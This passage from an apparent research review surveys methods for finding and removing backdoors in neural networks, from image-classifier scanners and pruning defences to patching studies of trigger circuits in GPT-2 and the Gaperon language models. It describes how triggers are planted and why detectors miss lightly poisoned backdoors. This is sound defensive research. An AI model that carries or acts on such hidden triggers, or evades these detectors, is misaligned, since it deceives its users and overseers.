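Liu and colleagues tested the scanner on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They trained most of the networks themselves and downloaded the rest from earlier studies.

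| Type of backdoor | Networks | Success rate of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Patch stuck onto the image | 110 | 90–100% |
| Filter applied to the whole image | 44 | 90–100% |
| Small change to pixel values | 16 | 90–100% |
| Downloaded: trigger designed around chosen neurons | 3 | 100% |
| Downloaded: traffic sign detectors | 3 | 77–98% |
| Downloaded: traffic sign classifier | 1 | 100% |

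The three sign detectors came from Gu and colleagues. The recovered trigger worked on 97% of images for the detector with the yellow square, 98% for the one with a picture of a flower and 77% for the one with a picture of a bomb. All three rates were far above the 5% for the clean detector.

The gap was smaller elsewhere. The best "trigger" recovered from a clean CIFAR-10 network changed the classification of 80% of the images, which is not far below the lowest rate for a backdoored network. Some of these patterns looked like antlers and made the networks classify images as deer. Most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers, so the networks had learned to treat antlers as overwhelming evidence of a deer. In *Training with More Confidence* (2022), Wang, Ding and colleagues trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 data, and the patterns they recovered from it worked on 87.6% of images on average.

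This makes it hard to interpret a positive result on an unfamiliar network. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 downloaded networks that estimated people's age or gender from photographs. They recovered a pattern that made one age network assign 88% of 1,000 test images to the 25–32 age group. The highest figure among the other 14 age networks was 57%. They called the network "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", which seems about right, since we can't tell from a pattern's strength whether anyone put it there on purpose.

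The headline claim of a detection rate above 90% also needs care. When Liu and colleagues compare ABS with Neural Cleanse, a scanner that doesn't examine internal neurons, the "detection rates" they give for ABS are averages of the recovered triggers' success rates, not the share of backdoored networks that ABS correctly flags.

The scanner also needs an upper limit on trigger size. Liu and colleagues normally set it at 6% of the image. When the real trigger covered 25%, the trigger the scanner recovered worked on only 40% of images. Raising the limit to 25% solved this, but an investigator who doesn't know the trigger has to guess how high to set it.

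Stimulation took 35 seconds for a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network but five hours for a face recognition network with 145 million parameters, because the scanner has to sweep every neuron separately.

### Is one neuron enough?

Liu and colleagues found that a single neuron could reveal the backdoor in all the backdoored networks they studied. The networks usually had several compromised neurons, between two and eight on average depending on the architecture and dataset, but a trigger recovered from any one of them worked. In 15 networks they also tried recovering the trigger from all the compromised neurons together, and the results looked no better.

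Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) got a very different result in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They chose backdoors of the kind that the scanner should find, triggered by a small patch that covered 3.5% of the image and worked on images of any label. They trained two architectures on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German road signs, and varied the proportion of training images with the trigger.

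When half of the training images had the trigger, Qiu and colleagues matched the high success rates from 2019. When the proportion was 11% or 1.5%, the backdoors still worked on over 99% of triggered images, but the scanner missed them, and the triggers it recovered worked about as poorly as those from clean networks. This failure is serious because attackers who poison training data usually alter only a few per cent of it, or less than 1%.

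Qiu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning changes a few neurons drastically, while lighter poisoning spreads the backdoor over many neurons that must act together. This would explain the results, but it is a conjecture because they measured how well the scanner worked, not how many neurons carried each backdoor. They also tested only two architectures and two small patches, which is too little evidence to conclude that the one-neuron assumption "is rarely held in practice".

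The two studies are difficult to reconcile fully. Liu and colleagues also used different proportions of poisoned data (1%, 9% and 50%) for their patches and filters, but they published only one success rate for each set of three networks. Qiu and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether this rate describes the best of the three. If it is an average, a rate of 100% means the scanner also succeeded with 1% poisoning, which contradicts the later result, but if it is the best case, the two studies may agree.

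Differences in the software may also have contributed. Liu, lead author of *ABS*, warns in the notes to the published code that one version works only on CIFAR-10 and may not support some architectures, so the tests on road signs may have required changes. Qiu and colleagues also used the code's fixed threshold, which flags a network if the recovered trigger works on more than 88% of images, instead of comparing the trigger's success rate with results from randomly chosen neurons. But no threshold could have separated backdoored networks from clean ones, because their success rates were almost the same.

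The obvious remedy is to stimulate several neurons at once. Liu and colleagues say this would need little new code, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that the investigator would need a way to guess which neurons work together.

### Does the trigger have to work on every image?

The scanner's second assumption is that the trigger overrides the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues' work on clean and poisoned training supports this with a geometrical argument, at least for patches. A patch replaces certain pixels with fixed values. If an image had only three pixels and the trigger set the third to 0.6, every triggered image would have the form (x, y, 0.6). These images would form a plane in the space of all possible images, and adding the trigger would move any image straight onto it.

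Wang and colleagues prove the general version for an ideal trigger, meaning one that always works and that no other pattern can replace. The images that activate the backdoor are then exactly the solutions of

Ax = b

where A selects the pixels that the trigger covers and b contains their new values. Wang and colleagues call this set a hyperplane, although strictly speaking it has fewer dimensions than a hyperplane if the trigger covers more than one pixel.

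Their abstract describes backdoor-related neurons as forming the hyperplane, but the theorem is about images. It would hold whether the network recognised the trigger with one neuron or thousands, so it supports the idea that a backdoor cuts across the whole input space, but not that one neuron reveals it.

Real triggers aren't ideal, since they sometimes fail and similar patterns often work too. Wang and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that sorted points in two dimensions. As they increased the share of poisoned data from 7.5% to 15%, the region where the backdoor acted became more like the flat strip that the theorem predicts. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that heavily poisoned networks are easier to scan.

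Wang and colleagues also measured neurons directly in a backdoored network. The trigger pushed the relevant neurons into the positive range of ReLU, where ReLU leaves numbers unchanged and the layer behaves linearly. But they trained this network with a method that confines the backdoor to selected neurons, so the result can't show that ordinary poisoning would concentrate a backdoor in the same way.

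In *UNICORN*, a later paper with the same first author, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether the trigger's effect is separable. They took a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trigger and found the direction in its activations that changed most when the trigger was present. They kept the triggered image's activation along this direction and replaced the rest with activations from 100 randomly chosen clean images. The payload still appeared 95.3% of the time.

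This is good evidence that the trigger's signal can override the rest of the image inside the network, as Liu and colleagues assumed. However, it comes from one network, and the experiment required knowing the trigger. A direction can also combine many neurons, so a backdoor could be cleanly separable from the network's normal activity even if no single neuron carried enough of it to cause the payload. That would help explain both the 95.3% result and the failures on lightly poisoned networks.

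The effect of some triggers depends on the rest of the image. Liu and colleagues tested a network with ten triggers, each of which only affected images of one label and made the network classify them as the next label in the list. They had to supply five extra images per label to check the recovered triggers, because each trigger has no effect on images of the other labels. The scanner recovered nine of the ten triggers. But it also recovered a pattern from clean networks that worked on 100% of the images it had to change, again by making them look like deer, because a harmless pattern can succeed much more easily when it only has to change images of one label.

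An attacker might also accept a trigger that works on, say, 80% of images. The selection rule works poorly in this case because it ranks neurons by their smallest rise across all the images. A single clean image on which the trigger fails can be enough to push the compromised neuron out of the top ten.

### What later scanners kept

Liu and colleagues entered a version of ABS in the first four rounds of TrojAI, the competition in IARPA's backdoor programme. According to Liu, the main idea stayed the same but the team changed trigger inversion. The original optimiser mainly looked for patterns that activated the candidate neuron, while the competition version also rewarded patterns that directly raised the output for the target label. This search can succeed even if the candidate neuron carries only part of the backdoor, because the pattern can also act through other neurons.

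UNICORN moved further from single neurons. It still assumes that a backdoor has a compromised part, but it uses optimisation to find that part and the trigger together instead of testing neurons one by one. The compromised part can include up to a tenth of the activations in the network's last convolutional layer, and the network must predict the target label even when the remaining activations come from a different clean image.

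Wang and colleagues removed this last requirement to test how much it helped. Across eight types of backdoor in one architecture, the average success rate of the recovered triggers fell from 94% to 65%. They also ran the full scanner on groups of 20 backdoored networks. It detected 19 of the 20 with triggers in the pixels, all 20 with colour filters and 18 of the 20 with more complex changes such as warping the image. It wrongly flagged one of 20 clean networks. Most of these attacks poisoned only 5% of the training data. Wang and colleagues didn't run ABS on the same networks, so these results aren't a direct comparison with it.

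The earlier hyperplane paper also focused on individual neurons, but during training. Its method looks for neurons whose activations are positive on nearly all the training data, removes training images that produce unusual activations in them, resets the neurons and continues training. Across the planted backdoors that Wang and colleagues tested, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 1.9%. The method failed against a patch 20 pixels wide on an image 32 pixels wide, and it only helps someone who controls the training, not someone who downloads a finished network.

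## What does removing or disturbing parts of the network reveal?

Switching a neuron off takes one test, whereas stimulating it means testing a range of values. But a neuron that serves only the backdoor does nothing on clean data, so someone who doesn't know the trigger will see no change when they remove it.

Some researchers use this lack of effect to find the backdoor. Others disturb the neurons until the payload appears without the trigger, or damage the network's ability to do its ordinary task until little except the backdoor is left. Most also want to repair the network, so they delete (prune) the suspect neurons and compare clean accuracy and attack success rate before and after.

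### Neurons that stay idle on clean data

Engineers originally pruned networks so that they would take less computation to run, since many networks have more neurons than they need. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used pruning against backdoors. They reasoned that a network needs spare capacity to learn a backdoor on top of its ordinary task, and that this capacity should lie in neurons that clean inputs don't activate. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly assumed that a trigger in a chip would use rare signals. But a chip tester tries to activate the rare signals, while pruning deletes the idle neurons without finding out what would activate them.

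The method runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. It then deletes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount (4% in the reported tests).

The first deletions have no effect because those channels respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the attack success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy holds steady. Eventually clean accuracy falls too. The user can only see this last change, so they have to keep deleting channels until clean accuracy starts to fall, and hope that the backdoor is already gone by then.

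Neither pruning nor fine-tuning was enough alone. An attacker who expects pruning can make it fail. Fine-tuning, which means training the network a little more on clean data, only changes the weights of neurons that some clean input activates, so the idle neurons keep their old weights, and the backdoor remains. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg therefore pruned first and fine-tuned afterwards.

| Network and trigger | Attack success rate before | After pruning | After fine-tuning | After both | Clean accuracy, before and after both |
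|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, a pair of sunglasses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Spoken digits, a noise pattern | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Traffic signs, a Post-it note | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% | 84.9%, 87.3% |

The traffic sign result looks worst partly because the backdoor was meant to cause any wrong label rather than a particular one. The 29% means that accuracy was still 29% lower, in relative terms, on signs with a Post-it note than on signs without one, and this drop includes every ordinary mistake caused by the note.

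In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked for unusually large activations instead of small ones. They used trigger inversion to build a substitute trigger for a classifier of German road signs. Adding either the real or the substitute trigger raised the largest activation in the last convolutional layer much more clearly than it raised measures that combine all the activations. They then deleted neurons whose activations exceeded a threshold, which they gradually lowered.

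At a threshold of 7, the attack success rate fell from 81.6% to 48.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.2%. Lowering the threshold to 6 reduced the attack success rate by another 5.4 points, but also clean accuracy by 3.8 points. So the deletions had begun to remove neurons that the network used for the ordinary task, while the backdoor still worked 43% of the time.

### Neurons that a small disturbance wakes

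Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb every neuron slightly and at once. They multiply a neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, so that its activation becomes

h = φ((1 + δ)(w · a) + (1 + ξ)b)

where a is the list of activations in the previous layer. Each δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε. Within these limits, an optimiser chooses the values that cause the most errors on clean data.

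An example with invented numbers shows why this can strongly activate a neuron that is nearly inactive. Suppose that on a clean image the weighted sum w · a is 3 and the constant is −2.9, so the activation is 0.1. With ε = 0.4, the optimiser can raise the weighted sum to 4.2 and the constant to −1.74. The activation is then 2.46, about 25 times as large. A neuron that is already active, with a weighted sum of 3 and a constant of 0.5, only goes from 3.5 to 4.9.

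Wu and Wang tried this on one clean and two backdoored versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. For any given ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one. In most of these errors, the networks predicted the attacker's target label, so the payload appeared without the trigger. The clean network's errors tended towards a different label.

Poisoning gives the target label extra training images (7,250 in one of the backdoored networks, against 4,750 for each other label), and this imbalance alone might make a disturbed network favour that label. Wu and Wang checked this by training a clean network on a similarly unbalanced dataset. It was about as hard to disturb as the original clean network.

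To decide which neurons to delete, they solve

min over m of [ α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) ]

- **m** is a list of masks, one per neuron, each between 0 and 1. A neuron's mask multiplies all its weights, so 1 leaves the neuron alone and 0 removes it.
- **L** is the classification loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are on the clean images.
- **The first term** is the loss of the masked network when nothing disturbs it. Deleting a useful neuron raises this term.
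- **The second term** is the loss of the masked network under the worst disturbance that ε allows. Keeping a neuron that is easily woken, and harmful once awake, raises this term.
- **α** sets the balance between the two. Wu and Wang used 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on resisting disturbance, and an ε of 0.4.

In the example above, setting the idle neuron's mask to 0 limits its weighted sum to 1.2, even under the worst disturbance. The constant can rise to at most −1.74, so the total is at most −0.54 and the neuron stays off. Masking it adds almost nothing to the first term because it was already idle.

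The algorithm alternates between the two problems. It starts each round with a random disturbance, takes one step to make it more harmful, and then one step to adjust the masks. After 2,000 rounds, it deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so the method has few numbers to learn and works with 500 clean images.

These are the averages over six kinds of backdoor, with 500 clean images for every method.

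| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning with large steps | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 92.5% | 1.2% |

Fine-pruning did much worse here than in 2018, mainly because it worked poorly against particular triggers. After fine-pruning, attacks still succeeded 65% of the time when the trigger was a faint random pattern blended into the whole image, but only 0.3% of the time when it was a faint wave pattern. With just 50 clean images, Wu and Wang's method kept every attack success rate below 6%, although clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%.

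The results depend on the settings more than these averages show. When Wu and Wang used ten steps instead of one in each round to search for the worst disturbance, the method deleted 296 neurons instead of 233 against the blended pattern, but the attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 31.3%. They argue that a strong enough disturbance makes many ordinary neurons look sensitive too, so the method can no longer distinguish them from the backdoor's. A user without the trigger would not notice this failure, because clean accuracy rose slightly. Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a known backdoor and reusing them. This worked across the attacks they compared, but one smaller architecture needed a different ε.

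### Reading sensitivity from the weights

When no clean data is available, each channel's sensitivity can still be estimated from the weights alone, as Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) do in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. They expect the channels that detect a trigger to react strongly to small changes in the image, because a small trigger has to make a large difference to the output.

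The measure they use is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If a channel has a Lipschitz constant of 5, a change of size 1 in the image can alter the channel's output by at most 5. Calculating this exactly for a deep network is hard, but an upper limit is easy to find. A layer with weights W can stretch a change by at most σ(W), its spectral norm, and ReLU can't stretch it at all. For channel k in layer l, therefore,

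Lipschitz constant ≤ σ(W_k) × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽¹⁾)

where W_k contains the channel's own weights. Every channel in a layer shares the factors for the earlier layers, so the comparison within a layer depends only on σ(W_k). Zheng and colleagues delete a channel if

σ(W_k) > μ + u × s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ(W_k) across the layer, and u is the only setting the user has to choose.

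Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 have a value of 1 and one has a value of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so with u = 3 the cut-off is about 1.8 and the method deletes the channel with a value of 3. If 16 of the 64 channels had a value of 3, the cut-off would rise to 4.1 and the method would delete nothing. The method needs the backdoor to be concentrated in a few channels, the same assumption that caused problems for ABS on lightly poisoned networks.

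Zheng and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how much a known trigger changed each channel's activation in a backdoored ResNet-18. The channels that changed most usually also had unusually high limits. The researchers report that deleting such channels greatly reduces the attack success rate for several kinds of backdoor, with negligible loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

However, a high limit only means that some input, not necessarily a trigger, might affect the channel strongly. The rule will also delete channels in many clean networks. If the values in a clean network followed a bell curve, about one in 740 would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is six or seven of the 4,810 channels in ResNet-18. Losing those channels may be harmless in a repair, but the deletions aren't evidence of a backdoor.

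### Suppressing the ordinary task

Networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Reese and colleagues describe how one team in the IARPA programme used this to repair networks with backdoors. The team's method, SEAM (Selective Amnesia), trains the network on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, without trying to find out which neurons were responsible for the backdoor. Training it again on a small set of correctly labelled images restores the ordinary task. Nothing in those images teaches the network to respond to the trigger, so the backdoor should stay forgotten.

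*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) picks out components by making the network forget and then recover. The method first adjusts individual neurons to make the network as wrong as possible on a few clean images. It then tries to recover accuracy on the same images by turning only whole filters (the sets of weights that produce channels) up or down. The filters turned down during recovery become the candidates for deletion.

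In *Quarantine* (2022), Chen and colleagues prune a backdoored network down to a sparse subnetwork. This subnetwork classifies clean images with roughly chance accuracy but still responds to the trigger. They then run trigger inversion on the subnetwork, where ordinary features no longer interfere.

This result differs from that of *Fine-Pruning*, in which the network lost the backdoor before it lost the ordinary task, because the order of deletion was different. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg first removed the channels that clean images activated least, which targets the backdoor, whereas Chen and colleagues removed the smallest weights wherever they were. Whether a backdoor survives pruning therefore depends on what the investigator prunes first, and not on the backdoor being inherently more fragile or more robust than the rest of the network.

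*BAN* (2024) borrows the idea of harmful neuron noise from Wu and Wang, but uses it to detect whether a network has a backdoor. The noise makes a backdoored network tend to predict the target label for clean images, which helps to distinguish it from a clean network.

### Cutting the paths that a trigger uses

Researchers tested most of these methods on images, but *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses tables of numbers. The paper's neural network classifies records of computer network traffic, each with 121 features, as benign or malicious.

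A path is a chain of weights that leads from one input feature to the output. It is active for a particular record if none of the neurons along it has an activation of zero. Since ReLU either blocks a number or passes it on unchanged, the network behaves like a simple weighted sum for any one record. The contribution of feature j to the answer for record i is then

φ_ij = β_ij x_ij

where x_ij is the feature's value and β_ij is its total weight along the active paths.

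Høyheim and colleagues calculate these contributions for every record that the network labels benign, and group records with similar contributions into clusters. They treat the largest cluster as normal and look for features that contribute very differently in the others. Then they find the paths that the suspicious cluster uses often but the normal one doesn't, and set the weights at the start of those paths to zero, which requires no retraining.

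They planted a backdoor in 1% of the data by setting one feature, the maximum "time to live" of a packet, to 66 and relabelling malicious traffic as benign. The clustering put 3,233 of the triggered records in a cluster of their own and only three among the normal records.

| Backdoor | Malicious traffic caught, no trigger | Malicious traffic caught, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, before repair | 91.3% | 5.2% |
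| One feature, after repair | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two features, before repair | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Two features, after repair | 90.9% | 90.5% |

After the repair, the network missed about as much malicious traffic with the trigger as without it, so almost no backdoor effect remained.

The task was fairly easy, though. The feature only took values between 62 and 64 in the original data, so an analyst could have spotted the 66s by listing the values. The method also needs data in which the trigger appears, so it can't be used on most downloaded models. Høyheim and colleagues planted both backdoors themselves in a single dataset, and they didn't compare their method with any other. They also acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting, so a person who knows the field has to judge whether a suspicious feature has an innocent explanation.

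### How well does removal work now?

The IARPA programme scored repairs on networks that the competing teams had not seen. Its measure, fidelity, combines the two things a user cares about:

fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before

A repair that cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81% would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The first factor is the proportional reduction in ASR, and the second is the proportion of clean accuracy kept. For a clean network, the first factor counts as 1, so a method that damages clean networks loses points.

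Reese and colleagues give results for a June 2024 round on image classifiers.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(They also give 0.97 for the last method, but 0.94 fits the other columns better.)

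Of the repair methods compared, pruning did the most harm to networks that had nothing wrong with them, which matters to anyone who repairs every network they receive as a precaution. The comparison is a little unfair to pruning methods in general, because the version tested in this round was a simple one rather than Wu and Wang's or Zheng and colleagues'.

The winning method compares each input's activations with those of 300 reference images and corrects them if they look wrong, without removing any part of the network. The corrections are made by a separate network trained on 288 road sign classifiers, half of them backdoored with patches. This training is a big advantage over pruning, but a user facing an unfamiliar kind of backdoor might not have it. The method also performed worse when the reference images came from a different domain, with the attack success rate in a related test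 rising from 18% to 29%.

There is less evidence for language models. For these, the programme replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. One team developed Tele-LoRA, which predicts a correction to a model's weights from its activations on harmless sentences. But the Tele-LoRA experiments that Reese and colleagues describe concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its safety training, rather than backdoors.

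Their verdict that complete removal is unsolved is consistent with attack success rates of 1% or less, because a user without the trigger can't measure those rates. Clean accuracy can also look fine while nearly a third of triggered images still produce the payload, as Wu and Wang's harder search shows.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg point out that the owner of a neural network can rebuild its function automatically by retraining it, whereas no comparable technique exists for conventional software or hardware.

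### Why successful removal does not prove location

Even if deleting some neurons stops the payload, the backdoor wasn't necessarily in those neurons. One of Wu and Wang's smaller experiments shows why. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, planted a backdoor triggered by a square in the corner, and restricted pruning to different layers.

| Where they pruned | Neurons deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
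|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 99.3% | 99.99% |
| Convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 99.0% | 0.4% |
| Fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 92.5% | 4.4% |

The two sets of deleted neurons don't overlap, yet deleting either one nearly eliminates the payload. Wu and Wang suspect that the neurons most closely related to a simple trigger lie in the early layers. This is plausible, since Gu and colleagues found dedicated trigger detectors in the first layer of a similar network. The later neurons presumably pass the signal on to the output. Deleting neurons at either stage would then block the payload without showing where the network detects the trigger.

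The active-path repair is an even clearer case because it cuts weights between the trigger's feature and the first hidden layer, which mostly stops the trigger's signal from entering the network. Whatever the later layers learned to do with that signal may still be there.

Deleted sets also contain many neurons that are not part of the backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, the attack success rate collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted, including all those that had responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs. In another digit network, with only fully connected layers, Wu and Wang deleted 560 of 2,000 neurons to bring the attack success rate down to 1.9%. It seems unlikely that all 560, over a quarter of the network, were devoted to recognising a square.

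Removing a backdoor also doesn't show that a method chose neurons for the right reason. Wu and Wang also ran their pruning without the disturbances, which they consider key to distinguishing the backdoor's neurons. The attack success rate still fell to a low level once they had deleted more than 5% of the neurons, though clean accuracy suffered much more than with the disturbances. A method will delete the backdoor's neurons first even if it ranks them only slightly below the others.

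A more convincing test would shrink the deleted set until every remaining neuron mattered, then compare the effect of deleting that set with the effect of deleting the same number of random neurons from the same layer. Even then, one neuron might matter only because it relays the signal, and another might seem unimportant only because other components compensate when it is deleted. The investigator would also want to run the test in reverse with activation patching, which requires knowing the trigger.

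## Which parts of a language model carry a backdoor whose trigger is known?

Researchers who know the trigger can turn the payload on and off and test which components cause it. The results suggest what someone searching for an unknown backdoor should expect to see.

### Comparing runs with and without the trigger

Each triggered prompt needs an untriggered control, preferably one that replaces the trigger with something harmless, such as a made-up phrase with the same number of tokens. Leaving the trigger out would make the control shorter, and it wouldn't show whether the model reacts to the trigger itself or to any odd phrase at the end of a sentence. The investigator then runs both prompts and records the activations of every attention head, MLP and layer.

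Mean ablation replaces one component's output in the triggered run with its average output on prompts without the trigger. Activation patching usually copies an activation from the triggered run into the control run. Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, which makes the test much like ablation.

A language model's last step converts the residual stream into logits, which are scores for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to an activation from the middle of the network, without changing either run, to see which tokens already score highest.

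### A worked patching score

The three-word Latin trigger mentioned earlier, which switches English text to French, belongs to the Gaperon models, a French and English family with between 1 billion and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted it for research, along with a similar trigger for German. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, study the French trigger in the 8B model. They measure the payload by D, the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English ones. A component's score is the share of the trigger's effect that it restores:

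recovery = (D_patched − D_control) / (D_triggered − D_control) × 100%

With the trigger, the median D was about 5.5. For the control, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens at the model's input with random noise, and the median fell to about −0.9, so the whole effect is about 6.4. If copying one component's activation from the triggered run into the control run raised D from −0.9 to 3.1, that component would restore 4.0 of the 6.4 and score 62.5%, close to the average score of the MLP in the last layer. A component that raised D only to −0.7 would score 3%, about as much as the most influential single attention head in the early layers.

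These percentages can add up to more than 100%, because if several components pass a signal along a chain, copying the activation of any one of them could restore 100%. Most MLPs in the middle layers had negative scores, between −5% and −20%. Kulumba and colleagues think this is because the copied activations didn't fit with the rest of the control run, and they don't conclude that these MLPs suppress French.

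The choice of control also affects the results. The random noise made the model produce repeated characters, bits of code and other nonsense in six of ten test cases, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The scores in later layers changed by only about three percentage points. But at layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the last token recovered 47% of the effect with common words, compared with 1% with noise, probably because the noise had also disrupted the heads that normally process the signal next.

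### An early study of GPT-2

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, worked with two much smaller models. The larger, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. They fine-tuned it on passages from books, and in 3% of the passages they inserted the phrase "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. They defined the attack success rate as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output. This was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

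They then applied mean ablation to one component at a time.

| Layer | Attack success rate, attention ablated | Attack success rate, MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablation in layer 1 stopped the model from writing coherent text, and ablation after layer 8 had little effect. The early MLPs clearly mattered more than the attention heads. However, ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together reduced the rate only to 0.12, hardly lower than after ablating layer 3 alone, so other components must have carried part of the backdoor.

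Lamparth and Reuel also tried to restore the backdoor by replacing the two MLPs with a very simple linear function, based on the two main directions in which the MLPs' activations varied. The attack success rate rose from 0.12 to 0.19. This is better evidence than the ablation alone, because general damage to a model might stop a payload but is unlikely to bring it back. But the replacement recovered less than half of what the ablation had removed.

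The smaller model had three layers and was trained on lists of positive, negative and neutral words. The trigger made it follow positive words with negative ones. The logit lens and ablation disagreed about whether the second MLP was involved. When the trigger was present, the logit lens showed that the ten tokens the first MLP favoured most were all negative, as were about three-quarters of those the third MLP favoured. The second MLP favoured only positive words, which would suggest that it played no part in the backdoor, but ablating it removed the payload completely. Presumably it passes on something the third MLP needs, in a form that doesn't yet show up as a preference for negative words.

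Activation patching was inconclusive in this model. Lamparth and Reuel copied activations from untriggered inputs into the triggered run, and this seemed to disrupt the model too much to show which components mattered.

In another experiment, they froze the weights of one MLP in GPT-2 Medium while the model learned the backdoor. Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 reduced the attack success rate to between 0.12 and 0.14. Ablation had shown almost no effect in the last three of those layers, so the layers that matter while a model learns a backdoor may differ from those that matter afterwards.

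### Heads shared with ordinary language

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) patched Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters to find out whether a backdoor creates new circuits or uses ones the model already has.

They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and translated both parts. For each language they also invented ten fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens per word as the real one. The patching score for a component is

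Δ = log p(y | control run with the component patched) − log p(y | control run)

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. Suppose y has a probability of 1% after a fake trigger, and that patching one head raises this to 2%. The head then scores log 2, or about 0.69.

To find the trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues gave each head its average activation from runs with the real trigger, while the rest of the model processed a fake one. To find the language heads, they used no trigger at all. They gave each head its average activation from runs with a French context, while the model processed an English context followed by a French continuation. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish, then took the ten highest-scoring heads in each case and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

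J = number of heads in both lists / number of heads in either list

If two lists of ten heads have five in common, they contain 15 different heads, so J is 5/15, or 0.33. The overlap between trigger heads and language heads for the same language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

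The models used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, as for French and German, so the backdoor training probably did not create the language heads. The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, although the similarity was weak for French in the 1B model.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language components. This is convincing for the part of the backdoor that produces French or German, but it is also expected, because a model that can already write French is unlikely to learn a second way of doing it. A payload that isn't an ordinary skill might need its own components, and Lasnier and colleagues say it is an open question whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

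To find where the trigger signal first forms, Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers at each token of the trigger. The signal gathered at the trigger's last token between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, whose signal first appeared at an earlier token and only moved to the last one around layer 12. In the 24B model, the signal formed within the first four to seven layers. They suggest that recognising a trigger may take a certain number of layers, however deep the network is.

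The trigger heads, by contrast, were mostly in the upper layers, so they probably act on a signal that the model has already formed.

Ablation gave less consistent results. Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the continuation, compared with removing the same number of random heads. For German, predictions became worse in all three models, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. For French, removing the heads had almost no effect in the 8B and 24B models. They attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models several ways to produce French. The shared heads can therefore help cause the French payload without being necessary for it.

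### Following one trigger through the network

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the best ten together restored 20% to 25%. Shuffling the nine tokens reduced the effects of these heads to nearly zero.

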